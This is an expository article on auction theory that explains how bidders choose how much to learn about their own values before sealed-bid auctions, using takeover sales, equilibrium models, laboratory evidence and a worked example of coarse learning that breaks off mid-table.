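# Learning One's Value Before a Sealed-Bid Auction, and the Strategic Confusion That Can Follow

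## Sealed-bid auctions when bidders do not yet know their values

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder secretly submits one bid and the highest bidder wins. Auction theory, the part of game theory that studies how people bid and what sellers earn, usually assumes that bidders know what the object is worth to them. Many real bidders do not, but they can find out at a cost, so before bidding they must decide how much to learn. Some bid on rough information. In some auctions, such a bidder could reasonably hold any of several beliefs about the rivals, and the best bid depends on which one. This is called strategic confusion.

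Company takeovers are a good example of costly learning before a bid. Kim and Zheng (2023), in *How Costly to Sell a Company?*, describe a typical sale in the United States. The seller first sends prospective buyers a short teaser, which may not name the company. Buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement receive a memorandum on the company's finances, products and management, and begin due diligence, which means checking the business before purchase. Those still interested name a rough, non-binding price. The seller then invites a few of them to a final round of site visits and meetings with management. Each finalist submits a sealed bid by a fixed date, without knowing who the other finalists are or what they have offered.

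The checking can take months. *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (Pernoud and Gleyze, 2024) cites a study of financial-sector deals in which legal and accounting fees average 0.47 per cent of the deal's value, or $4.7 million on a billion-dollar purchase, before any consultants' fees. More than half of the buyers whom sellers invite to an auction-style sale decline, and so never start checking, according to *Entry Competition in Takeover Auctions* (Gentry and Stroup, 2019).

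*Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions* (Thompson and Leyton-Brown, 2007) opens with a person at a car auction who cannot say whether the car is worth more than $10,000, $15,000, or $18,526. A test drive and online reviews would narrow the range, but they take effort, and the bidder soon settles on a figure while still unsure of it.

### First-price and second-price auctions

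In a first-price auction, as in takeover sales, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a rule William Vickrey proposed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961).

A bidder's value is the most that the bidder would pay for the object if fully informed. The value is private if nothing rivals know would change it, as with a painting that someone wants only to hang at home. Values in takeovers are not fully private. Kim and Zheng's bidders value a company less when competitors have seen its confidential information, because a losing rival can later use that information against the winner. The simplest theory ignores such effects and treats values as private and statistically independent.

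Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction knows that the object is worth 100. The table shows the bidder's gain from bidding 90, 100 or 120, depending on the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 90 | Gain from bidding 100 | Gain from bidding 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The bidder's bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not the price. Bidding below 100 risks missing a profitable purchase, and bidding above 100 risks making an unprofitable one. Bidding exactly 100 does at least as well as any other bid in every row, and would in any row that could be added. A strategy that does at least as well as any other, whatever the rivals do, is called a dominant strategy, and a bidder who has one can ignore the rivals.

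In a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 100 and bids 100 gains nothing even by winning. The bidder should bid less, and how much less depends on rivals' likely bids. Suppose the only rival will bid either 40 or 80. A bid just above 40 gains about 60 if the rival bids 40 and nothing otherwise, while a bid just above 80 gains about 20 for certain. The lower bid is better only if the chance that the rival bids 40 exceeds one third. Two bidders with the same value can therefore have different best bids if their beliefs about the rival differ.

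The usual way to determine these beliefs is Bayes–Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each bidder, each of which is optimal on average given the others' strategies and shared probabilities over everyone's private information. For example, suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the rival always bids half of the rival's value. The rival's bid is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, so a bid of b (up to 50) wins with probability b/50. A bidder with value v expects to gain (v − b) × b/50, which is largest at b = v/2. Each bidder's best response to a rival who bids half is therefore to do the same, so this is an equilibrium. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to (n − 1)/n of the value, or nine tenths with ten bidders.

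To make this calculation, each bidder must know the range from which the rival's value comes, know that the rival knows it, and so on. The second-price bidder in the table did not need this knowledge. Theorists use the term "common prior" for the assumption that all bidders start from the same, commonly known probabilities.

### Learning, then bidding

When bidders do not yet know their values, the game has two stages. In the learning stage, each bidder decides what to find out, pays for it, and sees the result. In the bidding stage, everyone submits a sealed bid.

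In Thompson and Leyton-Brown's model, a bidder has an unknown value v drawn from a known probability distribution. The bidder picks one inquiry q from a list that always includes the free option of doing nothing. The inquiry produces a signal a with probability p(a | q, v) and costs c(q, a). Neither the seller nor the other bidders see which inquiry the bidder picked. The limit of one inquiry is not restrictive, because an inquiry can have several steps. For example, "take a test drive, and if it goes well hire a mechanic" counts as a single inquiry whose signal is everything the bidder knows at the end. The model also covers bidders who start with some information of their own, by treating that information as the result of a free inquiry.

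The signal will often be coarse and may show only that the value lies within a range. The bidder enters the second stage with an estimate, the expected value given what the bidder has learned.

A bidder might investigate three things. The most obvious is the bidder's own value, which due diligence is meant to establish. Thompson and Leyton-Brown call this introspection, even when the information comes from someone else, such as an accountant.

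A bidder can also investigate its rivals' values. Pernoud and Gleyze describe how the telephone company GTE prepared for the American government's 1994 auction of radio spectrum licences. That auction was open, but the same preparation would have made sense for a sealed one. GTE's team worked out what each licence was worth to the company. It also checked which rivals were eligible for which licences, estimated their budgets, and assessed how well each licence would fit the rivals' existing networks. It then concentrated on the licences it had a reasonable chance of winning.

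Lastly, a bidder can investigate the type distribution, the probabilities from which the rivals' values (or, in a procurement auction, their costs) are drawn. This is easily confused with investigating the rivals' values themselves. A road builder might know from years of past tenders that a certain competitor's costs come in below $5 million on three jobs in ten, and still have no idea what this job will cost that competitor. Finding out that the competitor's machines are standing idle next to the site would tell the builder something about the cost of this job. Most models leave no room for learning about the distribution, because they assume a common prior, which means that every bidder already knows it. In Pernoud and Gleyze's model, for instance, buyers must pay to learn any value, including their own, but know from the start the distribution that all the values come from. Without a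 common prior, a bidder may know the distribution, too, well, roughly or hardly at all.

### Why the bidder should bid the estimate

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction has a private value, independent of the rivals' values, and can learn only about that value. The bidder is also risk-neutral, caring only about the average gain and not the spread around it. Thompson and Leyton-Brown proved that such a bidder should bid their estimate of the value, exactly as if it were the known value.

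Let s stand for what the bidder has learned, e = E[v | s] for the estimate, and m for the highest rival bid. The bidder gains nothing by losing and v − m by winning, so the average gain from winning at a given m is E[v | s, m] − m. Since m depends on the rivals' values and what they have learned about them, none of which has any bearing on v, E[v | s, m] is simply e. Winning at price m therefore gains e − m on average, the same as if the bidder knew for certain that the object was worth e. The reasoning behind the table still holds with e in place of 100. A bid of e wins when m is below e, where the average gain is positive, and loses when m is above e, where winning would bring an average loss. This is true for every m, so the bidder doesn't need to predict the rivals' bids. The money spent on learning doesn't affect the choice either, because it is already gone.

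For example, suppose the object is worth either 60 or 140 with equal probability and the bidder knows nothing more, so the bidder's estimate is 100. If the highest rival bid is 90, winning brings a gain of 50 or a loss of 30, an average gain of 10. If it is 110, winning brings a gain of 30 or a loss of 50, an average loss of 10. The bidder should want to win in the first case and lose in the second, and a bid of 100 does both. If the bidder wins at 90 and then discovers that the object is worth 60, the loss is bad luck, since the bid was right given what the bidder knew.

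### Which conditions the proof uses

The argument depends on E[v | s, m] = e, which fails if values are not independent. When several firms bid for the same oil field, low rival bids suggest that the rivals' surveys found little oil, so a firm should lower its own estimate when it learns that it has won. Economists call the losses of firms that fail to do this the winner's curse.

The step also fails if rivals can investigate the bidder's value, which is why Thompson and Leyton-Brown require that each bidder can learn only about their own value, a condition they call secrecy. Pernoud and Gleyze give a counterexample with two bidders, one of whom learns the other's value exactly and always bids just below it. In the example above, this rival would bid 59 when the object is worth 60 to the bidder and 139 when it is worth 140. A bid of 100 wins only in the first case and gains 1, while a bid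 of 200 wins in both cases and gains 1 each time. Bidding the estimate is therefore no longer dominant, even though the two values are still private and independent. This is the most awkward of the failures in practice, since GTE's preparations show that serious bidders do investigate one another.

All learning must also end before bidding begins. Sealed-bid auctions meet this condition automatically, but in an open ascending auction a bidder can watch the bidding before deciding whether to learn more about their value.

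*Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) shows that bidding the estimate in a second-price auction is a dominant strategy for risk-neutral bidders but not for risk-averse ones. Winning at a price equal to the estimate is a gamble with an average gain of zero, which a risk-averse person turns down. Suppose a bidder has 100 and gets satisfaction equal to the square root of final wealth. Buying the 60-or-140 object for 96 leaves the bidder with 64 or 144, whose square roots, 8 and 12, average to 10. Keeping the original 100 also gives a satisfaction of 10, so the bidder is indifferent between winning and losing at 96, and the right bid is 96 rather than the estimate of 100.

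The bidder still prefers winning at every price below 96 and losing at every price above it, so a bid of 96 is dominant, whatever the rivals do. Eső and White (2001), in *Precautionary Bidding in Auctions*, found that bidders who become less risk-averse as they grow richer cut their bids by more than the risk premium, the amount needed to make up for the risk. In the example the bid falls by 4, but a bidder who wins at a price of 50 is richer and minds the risk less, so bearing it is only as bad as losing about 2.7. If the rivals cut their bids in the same way, the price falls by more than the winner's risk premium, and bidders are better off when the object is riskier.

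Bidding one's estimate also requires being able to attach probabilities to the possible values. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2015), in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, studied sales of several identical goods under a generalised second-price rule, with bidders who cannot do this and cannot always rank two options. A bidder who knows only that the object is worth between 60 and 140 has no average to bid, and at a price of 90 may be unable to say whether winning is better than losing. For such bidders the rule no longer provides a dominant strategy, and every rule that does provide one performs inadequately. But Chiesa and colleagues proved that the second-price rule still comes close to the best total value any rule could guarantee in the worst case, as long as bidders avoid strategies that are clearly worse than others.

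### Where uncertainty still causes difficulty

In a second-price auction with independent private values and secrecy, bidders who do not know their own values have no difficulty at the bidding stage if they can assign probabilities to the possible values. Any difficulty must come from the learning stage or from another auction format.

Even in a second-price auction, rivals matter while a bidder is still learning its value, because the benefit of learning more depends on the price the bidder is likely to face. Sandholm pointed out that bidders may have to speculate about one another to decide what information to gather, although Vickrey's pricing rule removes the need for such speculation when they bid.

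In a first-price auction, the rivals matter at both stages. By Thompson and Leyton-Brown's result, a bidder with an estimate of 100 should still bid as if the object were worth 100. But the right bid for someone with a known value of 100 depends on how the rivals will bid, which depends on what they have found out. A rival whose value is either 60 or 140 will bid like someone with a value of 60 or 140 after a thorough investigation, and like someone with a value of 100 after none.

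## Whether to pay to learn one's value

A bidder's gain from learning its value depends on what its rivals have learned, because that affects the price it is likely to face. In the simplest models, each bidder either pays a cost c to learn its value exactly or pays nothing and bids its estimate.

### A game with two possible values

Thompson and Leyton-Brown study a second-price auction with two bidders, A and B. The object is worth either 0 or 1 to each, with equal probability, and the two values are independent. A bidder who pays c learns their own value and bids it. A bidder who does not pay bids the expected value, 0.5.

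Suppose both bidders learn their values. A gains from the auction only if A's value is 1 and B's is 0, which happens a quarter of the time. A then wins an object worth 1 at a price of 0. A and B each gain 0.25 on average, less the cost c. The seller receives 1 if both values are 1 and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.25.

Suppose only A learns. Half the time A's value is 1, and A outbids B and pays 0.5, so A's average gain is again 0.25 less c. The other half of the time A bids 0, and B gets an object worth 0.5 on average for nothing. B's average gain is also 0.25, and B spends nothing on learning.

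If neither learns, both bid 0.5. The winner pays 0.5 for something worth 0.5 on average, and the whole gain goes to the seller.

| Who learns | A's payoff | B's payoff | Seller's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 − c | 0.25 − c | 0.25 | 0.75 − 2c |
| Only A | 0.25 − c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 − c |
| Only B | 0.25 | 0.25 − c | 0.25 | 0.75 − c |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a cost above 0.25 nobody would learn, so the interesting cases have c between 0 and 0.25.

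### Which of the two should learn

If B learns, A does better by staying uninformed, getting 0.25 rather than 0.25 − c. If B stays uninformed, A does better by learning, getting 0.25 − c rather than 0. A therefore has no dominant strategy when deciding whether to learn, although bidding the estimate is still dominant afterward.

The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, where each bidder makes a definite choice. Only A learns its value in one, and only B does in the other. Each bidder would rather be the one who saves the cost, but the bidders are identical, so the game gives no basis for predicting which one will.

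There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each bidder learns their value with the same probability p. A gets 0.25 − c by learning, whatever B does. By staying uninformed, A gets 0.25 if B learns and 0 if not, an average of 0.25p. A is willing to randomise only if these expected payoffs are equal, so p = 1 − 4c.

When learning costs 0.1, each bidder learns their value with probability 0.6. Both learn 36 per cent of the time, exactly one learns 48 per cent of the time, and neither learns 16 per cent of the time. The seller's revenue is 0.5 when neither learns and 0.25 otherwise, so it averages 0.29. Each bidder's expected payoff is 0.15, which brings the total for the seller and both bidders to 0.59.

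In a pure equilibrium at the same cost, the bidder who learns gets 0.15, the other bidder gets 0.25 and the seller gets 0.25, for a total of 0.65. The total is 0.06 lower in the mixed equilibrium because the bidders fail to coordinate. When both learn, one of them wastes 0.1, because one informed bidder is enough to raise total value to 0.75. When neither learns, they save 0.1 but give up 0.25 of value. The seller is better off in the mixed equilibrium in this example, so a seller who could send the bidders a shared signal telling one of them to learn would have no reason to.

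### More bidders

As more bidders join, the number who learn soon stops growing. Suppose k bidders learn and at least two others bid 0.5 without learning. A learner gains only if their value is 1 (probability ½) and the other k − 1 learners all have value 0 (probability (½)^(k−1)). The price is then 0.5, so the gain is also 0.5. The average gain is therefore (½)^(k+1), before subtracting the cost of learning. An uninformed bidder gains nothing, since another uninformed bidder always pushes the price up to 0.5.

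Learning is therefore worth 1/4 to the only learner, 1/8 to each of two learners and 1/16 to each of three. At a cost of 0.1, learning is worthwhile for a second bidder but not for a third. The last bidder never learns if everyone else has, because the only uninformed bidder sometimes wins for nothing, as B did above. Thompson and Leyton-Brown combine these conditions into a formula for the number of bidders who learn in any pure equilibrium. It is the smaller of n − 1 and ⌊−log₂ c⌋ − 1, where n is the number of bidders and the half-brackets mean rounding down. At a cost of 0.1 the second figure is 2, so exactly two bidders learn if at least three attend.

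Making learning cheaper raises the number slowly. The table gives the results when there are enough bidders for at least two to stay uninformed.

| Cost of learning | Bidders who learn | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.906 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.982 |
| 0.0001 | 12 | 0.998 |

Cutting the cost of learning from a tenth of the highest possible value to a ten-thousandth adds ten bidders who learn their values. Once attendance exceeds the number in the middle column by two, inviting more bidders does not raise revenue.

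The bidders can also all randomise, as in the two-bidder game, and each then learns less often as attendance grows. Thompson and Leyton-Brown write that revenue slowly falls towards the uninformed estimate of 0.5, but the payoffs above imply a higher limit. With many bidders and a cost of 0.1, a bidder is indifferent about learning when there is a 40 per cent chance that no rival has discovered a value of 1 (½ × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1). This requires about 1.8 bidders to learn on average, however many attend. Revenue then settles at about 0.62, close to the 0.625 of the pure equilibrium. The total, after learning costs, is also about 0.62, against 0.675 in the pure equilibrium, so poor coordination still reduces the total.

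### Why one bidder's learning discourages another's

Two people's decisions are strategic substitutes when one person's taking an action makes it less attractive to the other. Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, give two reasons why learning before an auction usually has this property. Each additional informed rival makes a bidder less likely to win, and also makes winning less profitable, because the strongest of many informed rivals tends to bid high and raise the price. Information is useful only to a bidder who might use it to win at a good price or avoid a bad one.

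In the 0-or-1 game, the gain from learning halves with each extra learner. Thompson and Leyton-Brown proved that the most anyone can gain from a given inquiry falls exponentially with the number of bidders who make it. The result holds for any sealed-bid auction that gives the object to the bidder with the highest estimate, as long as values are private and independent and bidders investigate only their own values.

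They also proved that under any sealed-bid rule, the seller's expected revenue cannot exceed the highest possible value minus the bidders' total spending on learning, because otherwise some bidder would do better to stay away. If the object is worth at most 1 and learning costs 0.1, this limit is negative once eleven bidders learn. So although Vickrey's pricing rule makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy, no rule that bidders join willingly and the seller does not subsidise can make paying to learn a dominant strategy for every bidder at every level of attendance.

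### Do bidders learn too much?

In a second-price auction with private values, a bidder learns neither too much nor too little about their value, even though paying to learn may cause a rival to lose the object or change the price the seller gets.

In the 0-or-1 game with many bidders, the object's average value to the winner is 1 − (½)^(k+1) when k bidders learn. The kth learner raises this average by (½)^(k+1), which is exactly what that learner gains. Each bidder who expects to profit from learning therefore also raises total surplus, and the pure equilibria have the best possible number of learners. The waste in the mixed equilibrium comes from poor coordination, not from individual incentives.

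This is because the winner of a second-price auction pays the next-best bidder's estimate, which is what the object would have been worth in other hands, and so keeps the value they have added. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, proved that this holds in every setting with private values under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which extends Vickrey's rule to sales of several objects and to other group decisions by charging each participant for the loss they cause to others. Bidders then have the right incentive to learn beforehand, and the objects go to the right people afterwards. Bergemann and Välimäki also showed that with common values, where the object is worth the same unknown amount to everyone, no mechanism can achieve both in general.

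The earlier *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry* (Levin and Smith, 1994) applies the same logic to entry. Bidders must pay a fixed cost to evaluate the object and prepare a bid. Anyone who does not pay cannot bid, whereas an uninformed bidder in Thompson and Leyton-Brown's game still can.

Suppose values are private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The highest of two values averages 66.7 and the highest of three averages 75, so a third bidder adds 8.3 to the winner's expected value. With three bidders, the winner pays the second-highest value, which averages 50, and so makes an average profit of 25. Each of the three is equally likely to win, so each expects a profit of 8.3. A third bidder will therefore enter if the cost is below 8.3, which is exactly when entry benefits the seller and bidders as a group.

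Levin and Smith found that too many bidders enter when values are common. If an oil field is worth the same to every company, a second bidder adds nothing to its value, but enters for the chance of a profit that would otherwise have gone to someone else. The seller should charge an entry fee to discourage this.

Levin and Smith also conclude that, with independent private values, the seller does best to charge no entry fee and set no reserve price, the minimum price below which a seller refuses to sell. The standard theory assumes a fixed number of bidders and recommends a reserve price to take some of their profit. When bidders enter until their expected profit is zero, there is no profit left to take. The seller then bears the cost of all the evaluations through lower bids, and so wants the level of entry that is best for the seller and bidders together, which occurs without a fee or reserve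 price.

Bidders can also coordinate poorly when deciding whether to enter. If identical bidders each decide at random, sometimes too many enter and sometimes none do. Levin and Smith proved that once there are more potential bidders than could all enter profitably, each additional one lowers both total welfare and the revenue of a seller who uses the best rules. They suggest that sellers of complex or unusual items, which are expensive to evaluate, have the most to gain from limiting who may bid. Sellers of companies do this when they invite only a few buyers to the final round, although secrecy is another reason.

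### When one bidder's information matters to another

Most real cases lie between private and common values. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of several established firms that want to take over the same target. How well the target fits one firm affects that firm's profits and also matters to the others, who compete with it.

In their model, each bidder i has a component θ_i, which the bidder can learn at a cost. The object's value to bidder i is θ_i plus α times the sum of everyone else's components, so values are private when α = 0 and fully common when α = 1. The auction uses a generalised second-price rule. The bidder with the highest component wins and pays what the object would be worth to them if their own component equalled the next highest.

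Suppose two bidders have α = 0.5 and the second bidder's component is 40. The first bidder pays to learn, discovers a component of 60, and wins an object that would otherwise have gone to the second. The object is worth 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80 to the winner and 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 to the loser, so learning raises the total value by 10. But the winner pays only 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, and so gains 20.

The gap arises because the price must not depend on the winner's own component, or bidders would have a reason to understate what they had found. The price therefore leaves out part of what the discovery implies about the object's value to the rival. Bergemann and colleagues showed that the gain to society is always 1 − α times the private gain. This fraction is one half in the example and zero with fully common values.

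Because learning decisions are strategic substitutes in this model, the excessive incentive to learn leads bidders to learn too much. In the pure equilibria, at least as many bidders learn as would be socially best, and often more. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each bidder learns with a higher probability than a planner would choose if it had to be the same for everyone. The gap between the private and social gain from learning widens as α rises and narrows as more bidders become informed. If α is negative, so that good news for one bidder is bad news for another, bidders learn too little.

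This argument depends on substitutability, which can fail. Bergemann and colleagues describe two bidders with α = 0.5 whose components are uniformly distributed between −5 and 1, and a seller who keeps the object if its expected value to both is negative. An uninformed rival's component averages −2, which lowers the other bidder's value by 1, so even a bidder with the best possible component, 1, would value the object at only 0. Learning is therefore worthless unless the rival learns too, and each bidder's learning encourages the other's. With a learning cost of 0.01, it would be best for both to learn. There is an equilibrium in which they do, but there is another in which neither does. The bidders may therefore learn too little even though each one's private gain from learning is at least as large as the social gain.

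### First-price auctions and correlated information

In *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, Persico (2000) found that bidders acquire more information before a first-price auction than before a second-price auction when their signals are correlated. In an oil auction, for example, a company whose survey looks promising can expect its rivals' surveys to look promising too, so its survey is also evidence about how much they will bid.

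This evidence has limited use in a second-price auction, since the rivals' bids set the price automatically. In a first-price auction, the winner wastes any amount by which its bid exceeds the next one, so a better survey helps a company judge both what the field is worth and how little it can offer and still win. Persico derives the result from a more general one, that information is worth more in decisions that are more "risk-sensitive". Roughly, these are decisions, such as bidding in a first-price auction, in which a badly matched action does more harm.

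Levin and Smith reached a related conclusion about entry. When values are private but correlated, entry is optimal under the second-price rule and excessive under the first-price rule. Their reason, which differs from Persico's, is that for any given number of bidders, a first-price auction leaves the bidders more profit than a second-price auction does, and this attracts more of them.

Neither effect arises when private values are independent, because bidders who learn their own value learn nothing about their rivals. Bergemann and colleagues credit Mark Stegeman with showing in 1996 that the two auction formats then provide the same incentive to learn, and that this incentive is efficient. Bids in a first-price auction still depend on what rivals have learned, so Li and Tian (2008) restrict their analysis in *Equilibria in Second Price Auctions with Information Acquisition* to the second-price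 rule.

### Bidders with different costs

One bidder may have an expert on staff while another must hire one. In *Second-price Auctions with Information Acquisition Costs*, Abe, Onda and Yamato (2024) therefore allow each bidder a different, publicly known cost of learning, with private values drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that a pure equilibrium always exists and give a procedure for finding one. Except when a bidder is exactly indifferent about learning, the same number of bidders learn their values in every pure equilibrium, though not always the same bidders.

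In one of the paper's examples, four bidders have values equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Learning one's value is worth 0.034 if all three rivals learn theirs, 0.057 if two do, 0.083 if one does and 0.125 if none does. The bidders' costs of learning are about 0.120, 0.078, 0.078 and 0.052. The bidder with the lowest cost learns, as does either one of the two in the middle, and the other two bidders do not.

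The bidders who learn their values may not be those with the lowest costs of learning. If two bidders have costs of 0.078 and the other two have costs of 0.073, all four respond to their rivals in the same way, because both figures lie between 0.057 and 0.083. Any two of them may therefore end up learning, including the two with the higher cost. This result depends on bidders having to learn their value fully or not at all. When bidders can choose how much to learn, Li and Tian found that those with lower costs learn more.

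Abe and colleagues also found that once at least two bidders are uninformed, each additional uninformed bidder lowers the seller's revenue, except that revenue is the same whether one bidder learns or none does. They suggest that a seller may gain more by helping bidders learn their values than by inviting more bidders, but this advice can fail when few are uninformed. With three bidders whose values tend to be low, for example, revenue is 0.31 when all three learn, 0.32 when two learn and 0.33 when only one does. An informed bidder with a low value bids less than an uninformed one would, and with so few bidders that often lowers the price.

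### Do people respond to the cost of learning?

The best direct evidence comes from a laboratory experiment by Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss (2017), in *Opportunity cost, inattention and the bidder's curse*. They wanted to explain why some eBay bidders pay more at auction than the fixed price listed for the same item elsewhere on the site. They propose that checking the fixed price takes time, so it can be rational not to check.

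Sixty-four students each took part in 16 two-bidder auctions, for a total of 1,024 decisions. A student who lost an auction could still buy the item afterwards at a fixed price, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50 units of experimental money, with 10 units worth one Canadian dollar. Every student valued the item at 50 or more, so buying at the fixed price was always worthwhile. Before bidding, each student could spend 30 seconds either looking at the fixed price or earning money by moving sliders on a screen to their midpoints. The experimenters randomly varied the pay per slider, which changed how much a student gave up by looking.

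In theory, a student who looks should bid the fixed price, and one who does not should bid its average, 25. Looking saves a student 6.25 units on average if the rival has not looked, but nothing if the rival has, because the rival's bid then matches the fixed price. Looking is thus a strategic substitute, and a student should look only when the sliders would pay less than the expected saving.

| Pay per slider (units) | Students who looked up the price |
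|---|---|
| 0 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 77% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 6 | 10% |

Fifty of the 64 students (78 per cent) followed a consistent cutoff, always looking when the sliders paid less than some amount and never when they paid more. The auction winners who had bid above the fixed price without checking it earned 27 units on average, mostly from the sliders. They would have earned about 4 if they had checked the fixed price and bid it.

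Students' bids were further from the theory than their choices about learning. Uninformed students bid 32 on average, when they should have bid 25. Of the students who had seen the fixed price, only 13 per cent bid exactly that amount, and fewer than half came within 5 units of it.

The experiment is strong evidence that people learn less when learning costs more, but weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. The students looked up a price that was the same for both bidders, so they were not learning private values. The auction was ascending, although it worked much like a sealed-bid second-price auction because bidders could not see when their rivals dropped out. The experimenters varied the cost of looking but not what the rival knew, so they did not directly test whether students looked less when they expected their rival to look.

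Abe and colleagues cite an experiment by Vitali Gretschko and Alexander Rajko that comes closer to learning private values. In both second-price and ascending auctions, bidders acquired information more often than the theory predicts.

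## How finely to learn one's value

Most real bidders can learn a value approximately, instead of exactly or not at all. A firm considering buying a company can stop its checks once it knows that the target is worth between $50 million and $75 million. How early it should stop depends on how much each further step narrows the range, what the step costs, and how finely its rivals have learned their own values.

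### Cells and their cost

A partition assigns each possible value to exactly one cell. A bidder who chooses a partition learns only which cell their value lies in. Partitions range from a single cell, which reveals nothing, to a separate cell for each value, which reveals the value exactly. Pernoud and Gleyze require each cell to be an unbroken range, so a bidder cannot group the lowest and highest values together while keeping the middle apart.

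Economists usually make the cost of learning depend on how much uncertainty it removes. They choose a measure of uncertainty H and set

cost = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)],

where the prior is the bidder's probabilities before learning, the posterior is the probabilities afterwards, and E is the average over everything the bidder might find out. Costs of this form are called posterior-separable. They have the convenient property that two questions asked in turn cost the same on average as one inquiry that combines them.

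The most common choice for H is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the possible values. If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding out which of k equally likely cells holds the value removes log₂ k bits, so each halving of the range removes one bit. A yes-or-no question removes less than one bit when one answer is more likely than the other, because the answer is easier to guess. For example, a question to which the answer is "no" one time in three removes 0.918 bits.

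Another choice is the variance of the value, which is μ(1 − μ) for an object worth 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. *Playing Favorites with Inattentive Buyers* (Yoon, 2025) uses both measures and gives the example of an investor whose research moves the chance that an option pays off to either 0.9 or 0.1. Starting from 0.5, this research costs 53 per cent as much as certainty under entropy and 64 per cent as much under variance. The last step to certainty is therefore relatively more expensive under entropy.

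### What each halving is worth

Suppose a bidder's value in a second-price auction and the highest rival bid m are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bidder with estimate x bids x, wins when m is below x, and gains x − m. The average gain is x²/2, the area of a triangle with base and height x.

With no learning, the bidder's estimate of their value is ½ and their average gain is 1/8. With full knowledge, the average gain is the average of v²/2, which is 1/6. Full knowledge therefore raises the average gain by 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24.

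Now let the bidder learn which of k equal cells holds the value. The estimate is the midpoint of that cell, and the average of x² over the k midpoints is 1/3 − 1/(12k²). Halving this and subtracting 1/8 gives the worth of k cells:

(1/24)(1 − 1/k²).

The table compares this with an entropy cost of 0.005 per halving.

| Equal cells | Worth | Share of the worth of full knowledge | Cost | Worth minus cost |
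|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0313 | 75% | 0.0050 | 0.0263 |
| 3 | 0.0370 | 89% | 0.0079 | 0.0291 |
| 4 | 0.0391 | 94% | 0.0100 | 0.0291 |
| 8 | 0.0410 | 98% | 0.0150 | 0.0260 |

If 1 stands for $100 million, the first halving is worth $3.1 million, the second $780,000 and the third $195,000. Each costs $500,000, so a bidder who learns by halving stops after the second, with four cells. Three equal cells do very slightly better than four ($2.911 million against $2.906 million after costs), but a bidder can reach them only by starting with a question that splits the range unevenly.

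The benefit of extra precision falls this quickly because small errors rarely matter and cost little when they do. A bidder who bids x for an object worth v makes a mistake only if the rival's bid falls between x and v. This happens with probability |v − x| and causes an average loss of |v − x|/2, so the expected loss is (v − x)²/2. Halving the width of the cells therefore cuts the loss to a quarter.

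The result also depends on the form of the cost. The expected loss is half the variance that remains after learning, so removing a unit of variance is always worth ½. If cost is proportional to variance removed, a bidder should learn everything when a unit costs less than ½ and nothing when it costs more. Under the entropy cost, each halving of the remaining uncertainty costs the same but brings less benefit than the one before. No bidder would learn a continuous value exactly, because that would take infinitely many halvings.

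### One question each

A rival who also learns coarsely does not bid evenly over the whole range. The smallest game that shows the effect is a second-price auction with two bidders, whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each bidder may ask one free question, "Is my value above t?", and chooses t without seeing the rival's choice. Each then bids their estimated value, which is t/2 after a "no" (probability t) and (1 + t)/2 after a "yes" (probability 1 − t). This is a worked example rather than a published result, so the steps follow in full.

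If the rival's cut is t′, the rival bids t′/2 with probability t′ and (1 + t′)/2 otherwise. A bidder who asks nothing bids ½, which beats the low bid and loses to the high one, and earns t′(1 − t′)/2 on average.

Copying the rival's cut earns exactly the same as learning nothing. The bidder profits only after a "yes" when the rival has heard a "no", which happens with probability t′(1 − t′) and yields ½. Copying adds nothing because information has value only if it can move the estimate past a price, and here the answer moves it to one of the rival's two possible bids but never past it.

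Suppose instead that t is below t′. After a "no", the bidder's estimate is below both of the rival's bids, and after a "yes" it is between them. The bidder therefore wins only after a "yes" against the low bid, and the expected payoff is t′(1 − t)(1 + t − t′)/2. This is largest at t = t′/2, when the bidder asks whether the object is worth more than the rival's low bid. The payoff then exceeds that from asking nothing by t′³/8.

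If t is above t′, the bidder's estimate falls between the rival's two bids after a "no" and above both after a "yes". The bidder therefore always beats the low bid, which earns t′(1 − t′)/2 on average. After a "yes" the bidder also beats the high bid, which adds (1 − t′)(1 − t)(t − t′)/2. The best cut is (1 + t′)/2, which equals the rival's high bid, and the added gain is then (1 − t′)³/8.

Comparing the two gains shows that the best reply to t′ is t′/2 when t′ is above ½ and (1 + t′)/2 when t′ is below ½. At ½, both replies are equally good. In a pure equilibrium, one cut must therefore lie above ½ and the other below it, so t = t′/2 and t′ = (1 + t)/2, where t is the lower cut. The only solution is t = 1/3 and t′ = 2/3.

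Call the bidder with the cut at 1/3 A and the other B. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| A bids | B bids | Probability | Winner | Price | Winner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/9 | B | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/9 | B | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | A | 1/3 | 1/3 |
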